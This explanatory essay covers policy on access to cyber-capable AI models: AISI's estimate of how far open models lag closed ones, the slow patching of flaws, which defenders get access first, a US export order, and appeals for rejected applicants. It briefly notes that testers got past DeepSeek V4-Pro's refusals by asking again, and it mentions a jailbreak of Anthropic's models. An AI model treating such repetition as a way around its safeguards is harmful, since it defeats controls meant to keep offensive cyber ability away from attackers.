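Overall, AISI estimates that open models lag by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. DeepSeek's result on the network attack suggests a longer lag for that model, but attackers can choose the best open model available. AISI trusts its results from the short tasks more than those from the simulated networks, because it had few networks and they lacked active defenders. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

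Refusals barely slowed the testers down. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, and they got around this by asking again.

If the same lag holds for Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would appear between early August and early November 2026. The lag may be longer this time. AISI saw one of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has measured when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April, and it warns that its figures don't predict how soon open models will repeat that jump. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. That forecast covers closed models too.

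Either way, the window is short compared with the time patching takes. By 2 November, nearly seven months after the launch, open-source maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

Defenders who weren't among the first partners had an even shorter head start. Most of them could apply for a Mythos model only from 6 October, six months after Glasswing began. If AISI's lag holds, that left them about a month at best, and possibly no time at all. In a scheme meant to protect defenders from attackers with the same tools, when defenders get access therefore matters nearly as much as whether they get it.

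Open models also make refusals less effective, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can switch to a free model that can do the task. Defenders can switch too, but a bank that has approved only one supplier may find that harder than a criminal does. Once open models can do a task well, developers should loosen public safeguards on it, because the safeguards then mostly obstruct honest users. This applies only to tasks where open models are comparable to closed ones, and closed models were still clearly ahead on long attacks in July.

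### Who decides which defenders come first?

Critics object that private companies are choosing whom to protect. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI cybersecurity's "kingmakers" and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Lobbying favours organisations with contacts and spare staff, which a small water company is unlikely to have.

Anthropic can answer that it chose its partners by how many people they protect. It estimated that, for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The June group included power, water and healthcare organisations and covered more than 15 countries. If only 200 organisations can have a model, this is a good way to choose them, because fixing a flaw in a widely used operating system also protects people outside Glasswing. But the number of people protected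 is a weaker reason for keeping the limit at 200. Anthropic's better argument for the limit was that no safeguards were precise enough for wider release.

Developers also say that published criteria and broader tiers reduce the inequality, and the evidence since October partly supports them. An independent researcher can now apply for a Mythos model and knows what to send, which wasn't true in April. But two equally qualified companies can still face different tests because one got in early. Help Net Security reports that existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access, the least restricted tier, without a new review for the models they already use. A newcomer has to show why Red Team Access isn't enough.

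A separate objection concerns the US government's influence, and events in June give it some weight. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both off for commercial customers, although IBTimes UK reports that some American Glasswing partners kept the older preview. Officials were reportedly worried about Chinese access to Mythos and about Amazon's jailbreak.

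Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, said the abilities Amazon had flagged didn't seem unique to Anthropic's models. If he is right, the order took a tool away from defenders while attackers could still use other models with the same abilities.

Moon (2026) reports in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for selected organisations after two weeks. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but Mythos 5 returned only to approved US organisations. Foreign defenders who had met all of Anthropic's conditions lost access for a reason unrelated to their conduct. The same month, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a preview.

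This shows that a foreign hospital or power company can meet a developer's criteria and still lose access. It doesn't show that the government treats individual applicants for Specialized Access unfairly, because an export order covers everyone abroad at once. Axios also reported that the administration had used the phrase "radical Democrat" to describe a researcher who assessed Amazon's findings for Anthropic. The researcher's politics don't affect whether a jailbreak is dangerous, so applicants have some reason to wonder what else officials consider.

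Both companies now let at least some rejected applicants try again, so the complaint about rejection without appeal is less fair than it was in August. But trying again does little to help an honest applicant who can't find out why they were rejected.

Letting applicants who fail vetting appeal to a different human reviewer would help more, since most of them are probably legitimate. To avoid helping forgers, the reviewer could ask for another kind of evidence, such as a call to a former client, without revealing which document failed.
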